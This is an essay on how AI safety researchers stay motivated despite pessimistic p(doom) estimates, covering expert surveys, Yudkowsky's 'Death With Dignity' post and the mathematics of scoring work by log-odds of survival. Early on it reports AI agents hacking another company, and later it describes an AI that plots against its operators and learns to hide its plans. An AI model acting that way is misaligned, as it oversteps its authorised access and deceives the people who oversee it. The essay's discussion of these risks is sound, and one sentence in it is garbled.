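# Finding meaning in AI safety work when success seems unlikely

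## What it means to work on a problem you expect to lose

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of it deals with present harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, and some of it tries to prevent AI from killing everyone or leaving humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. People in the field often estimate the probability of a disaster like these, which they call p(doom). Some put it so high that they expect their own work to fail. Many of them carry on regardless, and they have written a fair amount about how they manage it.

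Researchers worry most about two routes to disaster, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to make a new pathogen, or they might lose control of it. An AI system pursuing a goal that people set may take dangerous steps nobody asked for. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives an example from that summer, when about 700 AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into another company to solve a problem. The fear is that a far more capable system could do something similar to power grids or laboratories, hide its actions and resist attempts to switch it off. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judges that today's systems are not capable of that.

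### How likely researchers think disaster is

The broadest recent evidence comes from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to almost 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and got 1,580 usable respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, summarizes the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18%. Only 26% gave at least a 25% chance, so at most about a quarter can think disaster is more likely than not. Only one in ten of the people contacted replied, and AI Impacts suspects that its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies.

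People can have this kind of worry and still expect things to go well. In the 2023 survey round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Forecasters who answer more tightly worded questions tend to give lower estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this one includes disasters that most people survive and excludes a loss of human power in which few people die.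 A revised text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists well-known people's figures but not when they gave them. Others surfaced in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and a senior colleague backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the episode. The nonprofit Palisade Research then released filmed interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, which the Czech technology site SMARTmania summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých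 AI laboratoří*.

| Person | Position | Estimate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | over 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dan Hendrycks | director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Holden Karnofsky | co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | 50% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Irving | formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50%, for extinction | SMARTmania |
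| Paul Christiano | former head of alignment at OpenAI | 46% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei | chief executive of Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner | 20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Evan Hubinger | head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% within a decade, for extinction | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | researcher at Google DeepMind | at least 10%, for extinction | SMARTmania |
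| Yann LeCun | founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Yudkowsky is also the best-known writer on the subject. A newcomer who starts with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, could easily mistake their outlook for the normal one. Most of the safety researchers in the table are worried, Irving very much so, but they do not treat failure as close to certain. Some may have changed their views since they gave their figures. Christiano's 46% is undated, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

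None of these probabilities comes from measurement. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. The estimates are also biased in both directions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts with strong technical skills have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, which is some reason to discount the lower estimates in broad surveys. But people who already fear a disaster are the most likely to take a job preventing one, so high estimates among safety researchers partly reflect who enters the field. Someone who arrives at 95% therefore has reason to be unsure of that figure.

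### Three low numbers

"This probably won't work" can refer to three different probabilities, and people often slide between them.

The chance of success in AI safety can mean three things. One is the chance that humanity survives, which is roughly one minus p(doom). Another is the chance that a given plan works, such as a treaty or a method for catching AI models that deceive their users. A plan can fail while humanity survives, because another plan worked or because the danger was smaller than people feared. It can also succeed while humanity dies of something the plan did not cover. The third is the marginal difference that one person's or project's work makes, which is the chance of survival with the work minus the chance without it.

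The marginal difference can be tiny even for an optimist. Imagine a researcher who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving whether or not she turns up on Monday. Her tool for catching deceptive models can only matter in the other 10% of cases. Suppose that a working tool would avert the disaster in one in a hundred of those, that she has a 30% chance of getting it to work, and that two times out of three somebody else would have built it in time anyway. Then:

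0.10 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.0001

Suppose an AI safety researcher's work raises humanity's chances from 90% to 90.01%. The inputs are only illustrative, and others could make the increase ten times larger or a thousand times smaller. She is no pessimist, but she may still go home wondering whether anything she does matters.

People who explain why they stay in this work or leave it are often talking about one of these numbers. SMARTmania reports that Nanda told Palisade's interviewers he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. That is a claim about his marginal difference, and he could make it whether his p(doom) was 10% or 90%. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, which is closer to a judgement about which plan could work.

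### What a hundredth of a percentage point is worth

A pessimist might think that humanity has a 5% chance of surviving and that her project would raise this to 5.01%, an increase of one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the project would save 800,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average if the same gamble were repeated many times. If ten people work on it for five years, that comes to 16,000 lives for each year of one person's work.

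The sum counts only people alive now and treats every failure as the death of all of them. Including future generations would make the figure much larger, while allowing for failures that leave people alive but powerless would make it smaller. Her starting probability doesn't change the figure, since going from 90% to 90.01% is also worth 800,000 lives. By this count, a pessimist has as much reason to work as an optimist.

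It is hard to think of another job with a figure like that, and for someone who decides by expected value it may be reason enough to do the work. But it may not motivate her from day to day. Her project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing whether humanity survives, and if it did, she would probably never find out that her work was the reason. Unlike a doctor, she has no patient she can watch recover, and by her own estimate everyone will most likely die anyway. Psychologists also find that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the size of a number (scope insensitivity), so 800,000 lives may feel much like 8,000.

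Some people distrust making decisions by multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with an astronomically large benefit. You think there is only a tiny chance he will keep his word, but if you decide by multiplying, he can keep raising the promise until its expected value exceeds the value of your wallet. Giving your money to whoever makes the biggest promise seems like a bad rule, so some conclude that very small probabilities should count for less than multiplication implies, or for nothing.

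Whether this applies to the pessimist depends on how small she thinks her chance of making the difference is. People routinely act on chances smaller than one in 10,000, as when they fasten their seat belts against the far smaller risk of dying on any one trip. If she put her chance at one in a billion, the calculation would still give eight lives saved in expectation, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion benefit from no benefit or a slight harm.

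That last possibility seems to me-sized estimates like these a more serious problem than smallness.

The chance of doing harm is a better reason for caution than the small chance of success. Suppose a researcher's project has a 3-in-10,000 chance of saving humanity and a 2-in-10,000 chance of dooming it, perhaps because a tool it produces also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. The net benefit is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of dooming humanity is actually 4 in 10,000, the same project causes a net loss of 800,000 lives in expectation, and she has no way to measure either chance.

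### Hope, effort and meaning

Even if she has thought about all this and still believes the project is worth doing, she may have trouble doing it. Akash's *Fighting without hope* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), is about people in this position. Akash knew many who thought their work was their best option but unlikely to help, and who struggled to stay motivated or avoid burnout. He suggests separating epistemic hope (thinking that your plan is likely to work and have a meaningful impact), emotional hope (feeling good about the plan, whatever your forecast) and effort (the time, energy and resources you put in).

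Expecting to succeed and feeling good about the work usually go together, but they don't have to. In Akash's example, Alice gives her plan an 80% chance of success, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than 10% and also works hard. He feels good too, because he is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on something so difficult. Carol is as pessimistic as Bob and also works hard, but she feels awful and is frustrated with herself and perhaps with her whole civilisation.

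Akash wrote the post because he thought people who said MIRI had given up were confusing losing hope with no longer trying. MIRI's staff had published very grim odds in a sombre tone, but they were still doing research, writing and mentoring. He concludes that hope helps but that a person can keep working without it.

The division is useful, though "epistemic hope" covers more than one of the low probabilities. Alice could be 80% sure that her plan will work as designed and still think humanity will probably die. Epistemic hope is also closer to what most people call optimism, the belief that a good outcome is likely, than to hope, which people can have for outcomes they think improbable.

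Akash offers several possible explanations for why Carol keeps going. She may think fighting is dignified, or that it makes sense when nobody knows the odds, or she may do it out of habit, to impress her friends, or because she has something to protect. That nobody knows the odds is a reason to act, since it counts in favour of the work whether or not it motivates her. Habit and the wish to impress friends are motives, which can drive her without justifying the work. Having something to protect may be both a reason and a motive, and it may also give her a sense that the work is meaningful, that it deserves part of her life.

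A reason, a motive and a sense of meaning can each be present without the others. The 800,000 lives are a reason to do the work, but they may not motivate someone to do it. A well-paid engineer can have a sound reason to do safety work and be motivated to do it, and still find it hollow. Someone else can find deep meaning in a project that helps nobody.

The difference matters in practice because a remedy for one lack may do nothing for another. Most of what helped Akash works on motive: the company of people he admires, fictional characters who face hard challenges with resolve, the curiosity he felt when he first read about these risks, and talking to friends. He offers these as personal experience and asks readers for theirs, so they aren't evidence of what works for people in general. None of them would show Carol that her project is any good. A more careful estimate of expected lives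 might, but she could feel no better afterward. Akash also suggests asking whether low motivation reflects something about your current plan, so Carol may feel bad because her plan is bad.

If survival looks out of reach, Carol needs something else to aim at, or a better way of aiming at survival. Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal to aim at "dying with dignity" is the most famous attempt at this. She has to decide whether the work will have been worth doing if it fails and nobody is left to remember it, and what she can honestly hope for in the meantime. She also needs a way to keep up the effort for years, and to know what would persuade her to change the plan or stop.

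## The 2022 proposal to aim at dying with dignity

Yudkowsky made his proposal after MIRI's main research had failed. In 2017, MIRI began a push to find new ways to build AI that people could understand and steer from the start. In December 2020, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the push had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main work. MIRI again described the push as having largely failed in its 2024 strategy update.

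Yudkowsky started talking about dignity about a year later. In November 2021, MIRI began publishing a series of long conversations between him and other researchers. In the first, someone asked what he would have everyone work on if he could choose. He said he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, so people could only hope for a "miracle" and prepare for it, which probably meant trying to "die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he thought most likely, in which everyone dies.

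Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a surprise that contradicts his model of the situation in a helpful way. For example, alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) might turn out to be easier in some way nobody has foreseen. Nobody can plan for such a surprise in detail, but some preparations would help with many of them. His example was a group of trustworthy people able to run large AI experiments without publishing the results. He thought that no such group existed and that almost any miracle would require one, so he wanted to build it before knowing what it would be for.

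In the same conversations he used dignity to rank ways of failing. He imagined an AI that openly plots against its operators because it has not yet learned to hide its plans. He expected the operators to train it until the plotting was no longer visible, then congratulate themselves. With more dignity, they would have tools good enough to catch the AI thinking about how to manipulate them. With less dignity, they would train it on the situations they should have kept back for testing, so that a good result would show very little. It would be worse to run a proper test, watch the AI fail and go ahead anyway, and worse still never to have thought of a test. Everyone dies in all of these scenarios, but the people in the better ones understand more of what is happening to them and would benefit more from good luck.

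### From survival to dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky turned the phrase into a full proposal in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He began by saying that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was Chris Olah, a researcher known for working out what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, Olah's methods would one day let someone at an AI company warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do about it, and nobody would know. The company would carry on, because the warning was uncertain and its competitors were close behind.

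Someone who sees the future this way will find it hard to care about improving the odds. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them from 0% to 0%. He was rounding, which hides the improvement. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular winter gathering, compares this to underflow in a computer. When a number is too small for the machine to store, it is recorded as zero, and doubling it still gives zero. Similarly, a person can feel that a very small chance of survival is no chance at all, even when she calculates that it is above zero.

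Yudkowsky proposed that people attach their feelings to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would, rather than to making it survive. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity, however low the odds were. He also said that someone who helps humanity gain one extra point of dignity dies with a hundred points of their own.

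Olah's work looks better on this scale. Without him, probably nobody would try to read an AI's plans from its internals. Yudkowsky thought it would at least be "a better look on our tombstone" if the managers got a warning and pressed on. Even if people ran out of time to produce a warning because the newest system stored its data in a slightly different format, he would still prefer a serious attempt to none.

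He defended MIRI's own record in a similar way. He was sad that its research had failed but not that anyone had done it, because nobody could have known beforehand that the problem was too hard for them. If they had never tried, they would have died wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. This consolation differs slightly from the log-odds because it rests on the chance of success the research seemed to have when MIRI began, even though in hindsight the work may have improved humanity's chances by very little.

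*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of the post, explains why someone might change their goal to solve a motivation problem. If you care about humanity surviving but think nothing you can do has a decent chance of saving it, one of your options is still the best, but people in this position often take none. They lie in bed, or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures. You could change your psychology so that tiny chances motivate you, which would be ideal but is very hard. You could persuade yourself that something you can do will probably work, which the restatement calls "hope", though it is closer to optimism. Or you could change your goal, as Yudkowsky proposes.

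Someone who aims at survival but expects to fail can look forward only to failure, because survival either happens or it doesn't. If she aims instead to raise the log-odds of survival, which can go up or down by any amount, she might make a little progress this month.

Changing beliefs looks more dangerous than adopting a new goal, which doesn't affect a researcher's forecasts. Beliefs depend on one another, so a researcher who makes herself believe that her plan will work also has to believe that the companies will adopt it in time and that her critics are mistaken. Soon she is making bad forecasts about matters unrelated to her mood.

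Aiming for dignity has its own danger, which the restatement acknowledges by comparing it to "trying to try". Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 essay that people who set out to try, rather than to succeed, tend to stop once they have made a convincing show of effort. His definition of dignity is supposed to rule this out, since a show of effort doesn't improve humanity's odds of survival. But nobody can observe those odds, so a tired researcher judging her own work could easily give herself credit for a hard week whether or not it improved them.

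Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, separates three claims in the proposal: that humanity is very likely doomed, that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, and that "dying with dignity" is the right mindset for doing so. Ladish disputes the third claim even if the first two are true.

### Two senses of dignity

In ordinary English, dignity means being worthy of respect, and people often call a death dignified when the person has stopped fighting it. A patient who wants to die on her own terms, without broken ribs and a large bill, may ask doctors not to resuscitate her, choosing dignity over a slightly better chance of living.

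Her choice would lose points by Yudkowsky's measure. When an imaginary questioner in his post asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky calls the idea ridiculous because it wouldn't improve humanity's odds of survival. He also refuses to pretend that he doesn't regret the end of the world. A patient who arranges to have her body frozen, in case future medicine can revive her, is closer to what he has in mind.

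He allows for rest. He says he fought hardest when he put humanity's chances of survival at around 50%, because effort could shift the probability most at that point, and that he partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was trying somewhat less hard and thought he could be kind to himself about it.

Yudkowsky also uses "dignity" in its ordinary sense. He thinks a species earns respect by making a real effort to survive, and the words "tombstone" and "prouder" would be out of place if he cared only about log odds. As a shortcut, he recommends asking whether an action would feel dignified instead of calculating its effect on the odds of survival, because the feeling usually gives the same answer faster.

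The shortcut is reliable only to the extent that the two senses of dignity agree. An action can be admirable but useless, like writing a beautiful farewell to the human race, or look ridiculous but improve the odds. Yudkowsky argues that the senses agree on self-deception, desperate schemes, public panic and lying, the cases he cares about most. He gives reasons in each case but no evidence that people who use the shortcut make better decisions.

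### Comfortable improbabilities

The longest argument in the post is against a way of thinking that tempts people who are losing. Someone with a clever plan for saving the world is given strong arguments that it can't work, and she replies that if they are right then everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well assume they are wrong. Yudkowsky calls such an assumption a comfortable improbability.

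A safety researcher is right to think hard about the cases where her work could succeed, because it can only make a difference in those cases. The reasoning is tempting because it resembles this sound approach, but a researcher who follows it forgets how unlikely those cases are when she compares plans.

Suppose a researcher has a plan that needs every AI company to stop for ten years. She thinks there is a 2% chance of that happening, and if it did, the plan would have a 50% chance of saving humanity. A second plan needs no pause and has a 2% chance of saving humanity. The first plan's overall chance is 0.02 × 0.50, or 1%, so the second is twice as likely to work. If she assumes the pause will happen, she will compare 50% with 2% and choose the worse plan.

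People also rarely stop at one assumption. Someone who has assumed away one unpleasant fact meets another, decides that it too would mean doom, and assumes it away as well. If she makes five such assumptions, each independent of the others and with a one-in-five chance of being true, the world she is planning for has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Yudkowsky says that if there were ever a good case for betting everything on an improbable assumption, you could do it exactly once. In his experience, people who think this way don't keep count of their assumptions.

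He expects most surprises in a new and unforgiving field to be bad. Engineers who are badly wrong about a rocket usually see it explode sooner, and seldom find that it flies on half the fuel. A plan that seems certain to work, even to him, might therefore have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has almost none. These figures are his intuition, and he cites no past projects to support them. He also thinks desperate schemes do harm, because they take people and money from work based on a realistic view of the situation.

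His argument rests on a picture of how humanity might survive. He thinks it more likely that the survivors kept working in the grim world they believed they were in, until something unexpected went their way and they had the skills and clear heads to use it, than that they bet on one particular stroke of luck and got it. This is the preparation for a miracle he had talked about in 2021. He can't know what the surviving worlds look like, but part of his argument is that some helpful surprise is more likely than any specific one, so preparation that suits many surprises has more chances to help.

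The advice is more useful to people who can tell a comfortable improbability from an ordinary long shot. Someone who believes a treaty has a 3% chance, says so, and still thinks it is the best thing to work on has not assumed anything false. If she starts turning down other projects because "we're dead without the treaty anyway", she has begun to assume that the treaty will happen.

### Desperate acts and plain speech

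Yudkowsky argues that people who think the world is ending still have something to lose, though they may conclude otherwise and decide that ordinary morality no longer applies. On his scale, someone who halves a tiny chance of survival loses one bit, the same amount someone else would gain by doubling it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with a bank robbery. When asked whether they should rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think of the likelihood of getting caught, the damage to trust and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. They can safely judge actions by their consequences because they notice most of them. Others think only of how the money would help the poor. They know that robbing banks is a bad idea, but they mistake the reasons against it for objections to weighing consequences, when those reasons are themselves consequences.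 Yudkowsky tells this second group to stop calculating expected value and go by their intuitive sense of what is right.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* turns this into a rule of thumb. If an action is very unusual and looks bad to many people, it probably is bad, and you shouldn't take it just because you've worked out that it's good for humanity.

The rule is sensible, but its weak point is that people have to apply it to themselves. Those who overlook the consequences of a drastic act are unlikely to notice the oversight, and the more certain they feel, the less they will think the warning applies to them. The rule of thumb helps because it is based on other people's reactions, which are easier to check than one's own blind spots.

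Yudkowsky also advises against public panic, such as running through the streets wailing about doom. He suggests that people who need to break down do so in private or with a trusted friend. Wailing is undignified in the ordinary sense, and it makes onlookers think that people who believe in the danger can't control themselves. Fewer people would then listen if an unexpected chance came.

He also doesn't think anyone should lie to keep up morale. Another questioner suggests that a calm, ignorant public would stay out of the way, and that a group could raise more money by exaggerating how much hope there is. He answers that anyone who reasons like this should stop calculating expected value altogether. If people must die, he would rather they told the truth to others and to themselves until the end.

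He then addresses the worry that telling the truth may drive some people to desperate acts. He says he had tried for years not to panic people, and that this had worked no better than the other things he had tried. By 2022 he saw no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked openly about the danger. That is a reasonable guess for someone who has run out of ideas, since a frank description of the problem may reach someone who has one, but it offers little to readers who believe him and have no ideas either.

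### What was a joke

The post ends with a questioner asking whether it is just an April Fool's joke, given its date. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and then says that it is really a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. When the questioner asks whether to live in the world where the post is a joke or the one where it is serious, he advises finding out what is true and letting nothing else influence the answer. He had explained that he wanted to leave an easy way out for anyone likely to panic.

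The post's ending confused other readers too, even though the post argued for speaking plainly. Speyer quotes the post at length but still doesn't know how seriously to take it, or how far Yudkowsky endorsed it. Some readers thought it meant that MIRI had given up.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, tried to clarify the proposal in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed. He said that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest stated Yudkowsky's real views in his usual colloquial style and described a way of thinking that he had found fairly motivating. Bensinger did not consider "dying with dignity" a strategy, because a high p(doom) is a belief and "dying with dignity" is a framing, and neither determines what an organisation should do.

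He went through several readings of the title and said whether each was true:

| Reading | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, mostly think success is very unlikely, and they plan accordingly | True |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity | False |
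| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI | False |
| MIRI will stay pessimistic even if the situation improves | False |

The pessimism wasn't new. Soares had reportedly put the chance of building adequate safeguards at 5% as early as 2014. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico where important people in AI seemed cooperative and well informed, but later returned to his earlier view. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post in 2022 because he and Soares had grown even more pessimistic, were less sure which actions would help, and had come to think that candid conversation was one of the better remaining chances.

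To show that the research team did not all agree, Bensinger cited a survey he had run about a year earlier. He had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers gave answers of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Five answers are weak evidence of what MIRI's staff believed on average, and Bensinger warned that the people who replied might be much more or less pessimistic than the rest. The question also differs from p(doom), since it includes disasters that people survive and excludes those that people deliberately use AI to cause. But Bensinger only needed to refute a claim about everyone, and a few answers are enough for that. Three of the five, who worked at the organisation most famous for despair, thought there was at least a 30% chance of avoiding this kind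 of disaster, rather than the post's "0%".

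## Scoring work by the log-odds of survival

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so to find out how much dignity her project is worth, a researcher must calculate how much it changes those log-odds.

Odds are another way of writing a probability. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the odds of survival are p/(1−p), the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

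L = ln(p/(1−p))

L is 0 at a 50% chance, negative below that and positive above it, and it has no limit in either direction. One bit, a doubling of the odds, adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to L from any starting point. Solving for p turns log-odds back into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

The graph of p against L, called the logistic curve, is shaped like a stretched S. It is almost flat just above zero, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens again just below one. Howes points out in the blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that nearly all the climb happens between L = −5 and L = 5, where p rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky places humanity on the flat stretch at the bottom left, where even a large increase in L barely raises p. Yudkowsky describes log-odds as the graph on which the curve becomes a straight line, so equal increases in L look the same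 size everywhere.

### What one bit buys

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 25% | 40% | 15 | 1.2 billion |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 380 million |

Every row represents the same gain in dignity, but gaining one bit when the chance of survival is 50% saves about 167 times as many people in expectation as gaining one bit when it is 0.1%.

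For small changes there is a formula. Differentiating p with respect to L gives

dp/dL = e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L))² = p(1−p)

This is the slope of the logistic curve. It is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival and about 0.001 at a 0.1% chance, so the same small increase in L adds about 250 times as much to the chance of survival at 50% as at 0.1%.

Equal gains in the probability of survival can also earn unequal scores. Suppose a pessimist's project raises humanity's chances from 5% to 5.01% and an optimist's raises them from 90% to 90.01%. Both save 800,000 lives in expectation. The pessimist's project adds 0.0001/(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.0021, to L, and the optimist's adds 0.0001/(0.90 × 0.10), or 0.0011, so the pessimist earns nearly twice as much dignity.

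These sums treat survival as a single hurdle. Howes also considers a danger that comes back every year. If the chance of extinction is 50% a year, humanity can expect to last two years, and halving the chance adds two more. At 1% a year, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and halving the chance adds another 100, which is fifty times as many years for a reduction that looks smaller. Log-odds match neither the single hurdle nor the recurring danger, since they give about 1.6 bits for going from 50% to 25% and about one bit for going from 1% to 0.5%. People who give a p(doom) for AI mostly seem to have a single hurdle in mind, the arrival of AI much more capable than humans, so the lives in the table are probably closer to what they care about.

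### Why anyone would count this way

Log-odds let people with very different forecasts agree about progress. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post, who disagreed with most of its factual claims, liked the scale for this reason. He imagined researchers solving a problem that everyone in the field considers very important. An optimist might lower her p(doom) from 20% to 10%, while a pessimist lowers his from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, she sees ten times as much progress as he does. But her odds of survival have risen from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of 1.17 bits, and his have risen from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of 1.01 bits. They nearly agree about how much the discovery helped and disagree mainly about how much remains to be done.

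Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit makes a single guess ten times as likely to open the lock, a gain of about 3.3 bits, whether the lock has three dials or ten, though someone who believes it has ten still expects opening it to take all night.

There is also a simple model in which research adds log-odds at a steady rate. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of humanity's research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody can predict exactly how good the research will turn out to be, so suppose its quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean m and spread s. The chance of success is then

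p = 1/(1 + e^(−(m−T)/s))

and therefore L = (m−T)/s. Improving the research by one unit adds 1/s to L, and T has dropped out of the calculation. Optimists and pessimists can disagree completely about T and still give a project the same score.

This result depends on the choice of distribution, though. If quality follows a normal distribution, which is at least as natural a guess, one more unit of quality adds about twice as much to L when the chance of success is 0.1% as when it is 50%. Howes quotes the statistician Paul Allison's warning that the log-odds formula is popular mainly because it is mathematically convenient, which doesn't make it realistic. Howes wanted a scale on which each step away from extinction deserves the same resources, and he says he has no good case that log-odds is that scale.

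### A lottery with the wrong winner

Another commenter found a more basic problem, which appears when someone averages log-odds over an uncertain future.

Suppose a researcher must choose between two plans. The steady plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival whatever happens. The treaty plan depends on whether governments sign a treaty, which she thinks is 50% likely. Humanity's chance is 1% if they sign and 0.1% if they refuse. The treaty plan's overall chance is the average, 0.55%, which is 0.05 percentage points better than the steady plan, or 4 million more lives saved in expectation.

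If she averages log-odds instead, the steady plan scores higher. The other plan's L is −4.60 at 1% and −6.91 at 0.1%. The average is −5.75, equivalent to a 0.32% chance, which is well below the steady plan's L of −5.29.

Taking a logarithm does no harm by itself, because L always rises when p rises. If she works out the treaty plan's 0.55% chance first and then converts it to log-odds, she gets −5.20 and picks the right plan. She goes wrong only if she converts each outcome separately and then averages the results. Her choice therefore depends on whether she scores the treaty plan before or after she finds out what the governments did, even though the plan and its chances are the same.

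The commenter called this incoherent because it conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post about betting, summarises the theorem as saying that we should act as if we were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is. The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions. If the only outcomes are that humanity survives or doesn't, a plan's expected utility rises linearly with p, so a consistent person who wants humanity to survive always picks the plan with the higher p.

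*On expected utility, part 2* uses coin flips to show why consistency matters. You hold a ticket that saves five lives if a coin lands heads. The coin lands heads, and someone offers to swap your ticket for a second flip, which will save fifteen lives or none. If you would accept then, it would be odd to say before the first flip that you would refuse. The researcher who averages log-odds is similarly inconsistent, because she ranks the same two plans one way in advance and the other way afterwards.

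Her rule can also make her avoid information. Say she has chosen the treaty plan, and a diplomat offers to tell her today what the governments will decide. She puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.55%, or log-odds of −5.20. Once she hears the answer, the log-odds will be either −4.60 or −6.91, for an average of −5.75, so she expects the answer to lower them by 0.55, or 0.8 bits of dignity. If her goal is expected log-odds, she should refuse to listen unless the news would improve her plans by more than that. If her goal is the probability of survival, free information can't hurt her, because at worst she can ignore it.

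A rule that rewards staying ignorant would often reverse the order in which Yudkowsky ranked ways of failing in 2021. He put people who never thought of testing their AI below people who tested it, saw it fail and went ahead anyway.

The commenter attributed the problem to the logarithm being convex (curving upward), but the logarithm is concave (curving downward). The log-odds function is also concave for any p below one half, which is why uncertainty lowers the average there. Above one half it is convex, so the mistake reverses and uncertainty raises the average. Suppose an optimist can choose between a certain 99.5% chance of survival and an even lottery between 99% and 99.9%. The lottery is worse because it averages 99.45%, but its average log-odds correspond to a 99.68% chance. Someone maximising expected log-odds would therefore choose the lottery, even though it lowers humanity's chance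 of survival.

### The gambler's reply

A reply to the objection compares the use of log-odds to the way a careful gambler bets.

If a bet doubles your stake 51% of the time and loses it the other 49%, staking all your money increases your expected wealth by 2% each time. But if you do this ten times, you have a 99.9% chance of going bankrupt. The average is high because about one person in 840 wins every bet and ends up with 1,024 times her starting money.

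Gamblers avoid this with the Kelly criterion. *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020) explains that it maximises the expected logarithm of your money instead of the expected amount. To show how cautious this is, the post gives the example of someone with $1,000 who would risk no more than $750 for an even chance to win $3,000. Losing would divide her money by four and winning would multiply it by four, which cancel out on a logarithmic scale. In plain dollars the bet looks excellent, because it would leave her with $2,125 on average.

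For the 51% bet, let f be the fraction of your money that you stake. The expected logarithm changes by

0.51 ln(1+f) + 0.49 ln(1−f)

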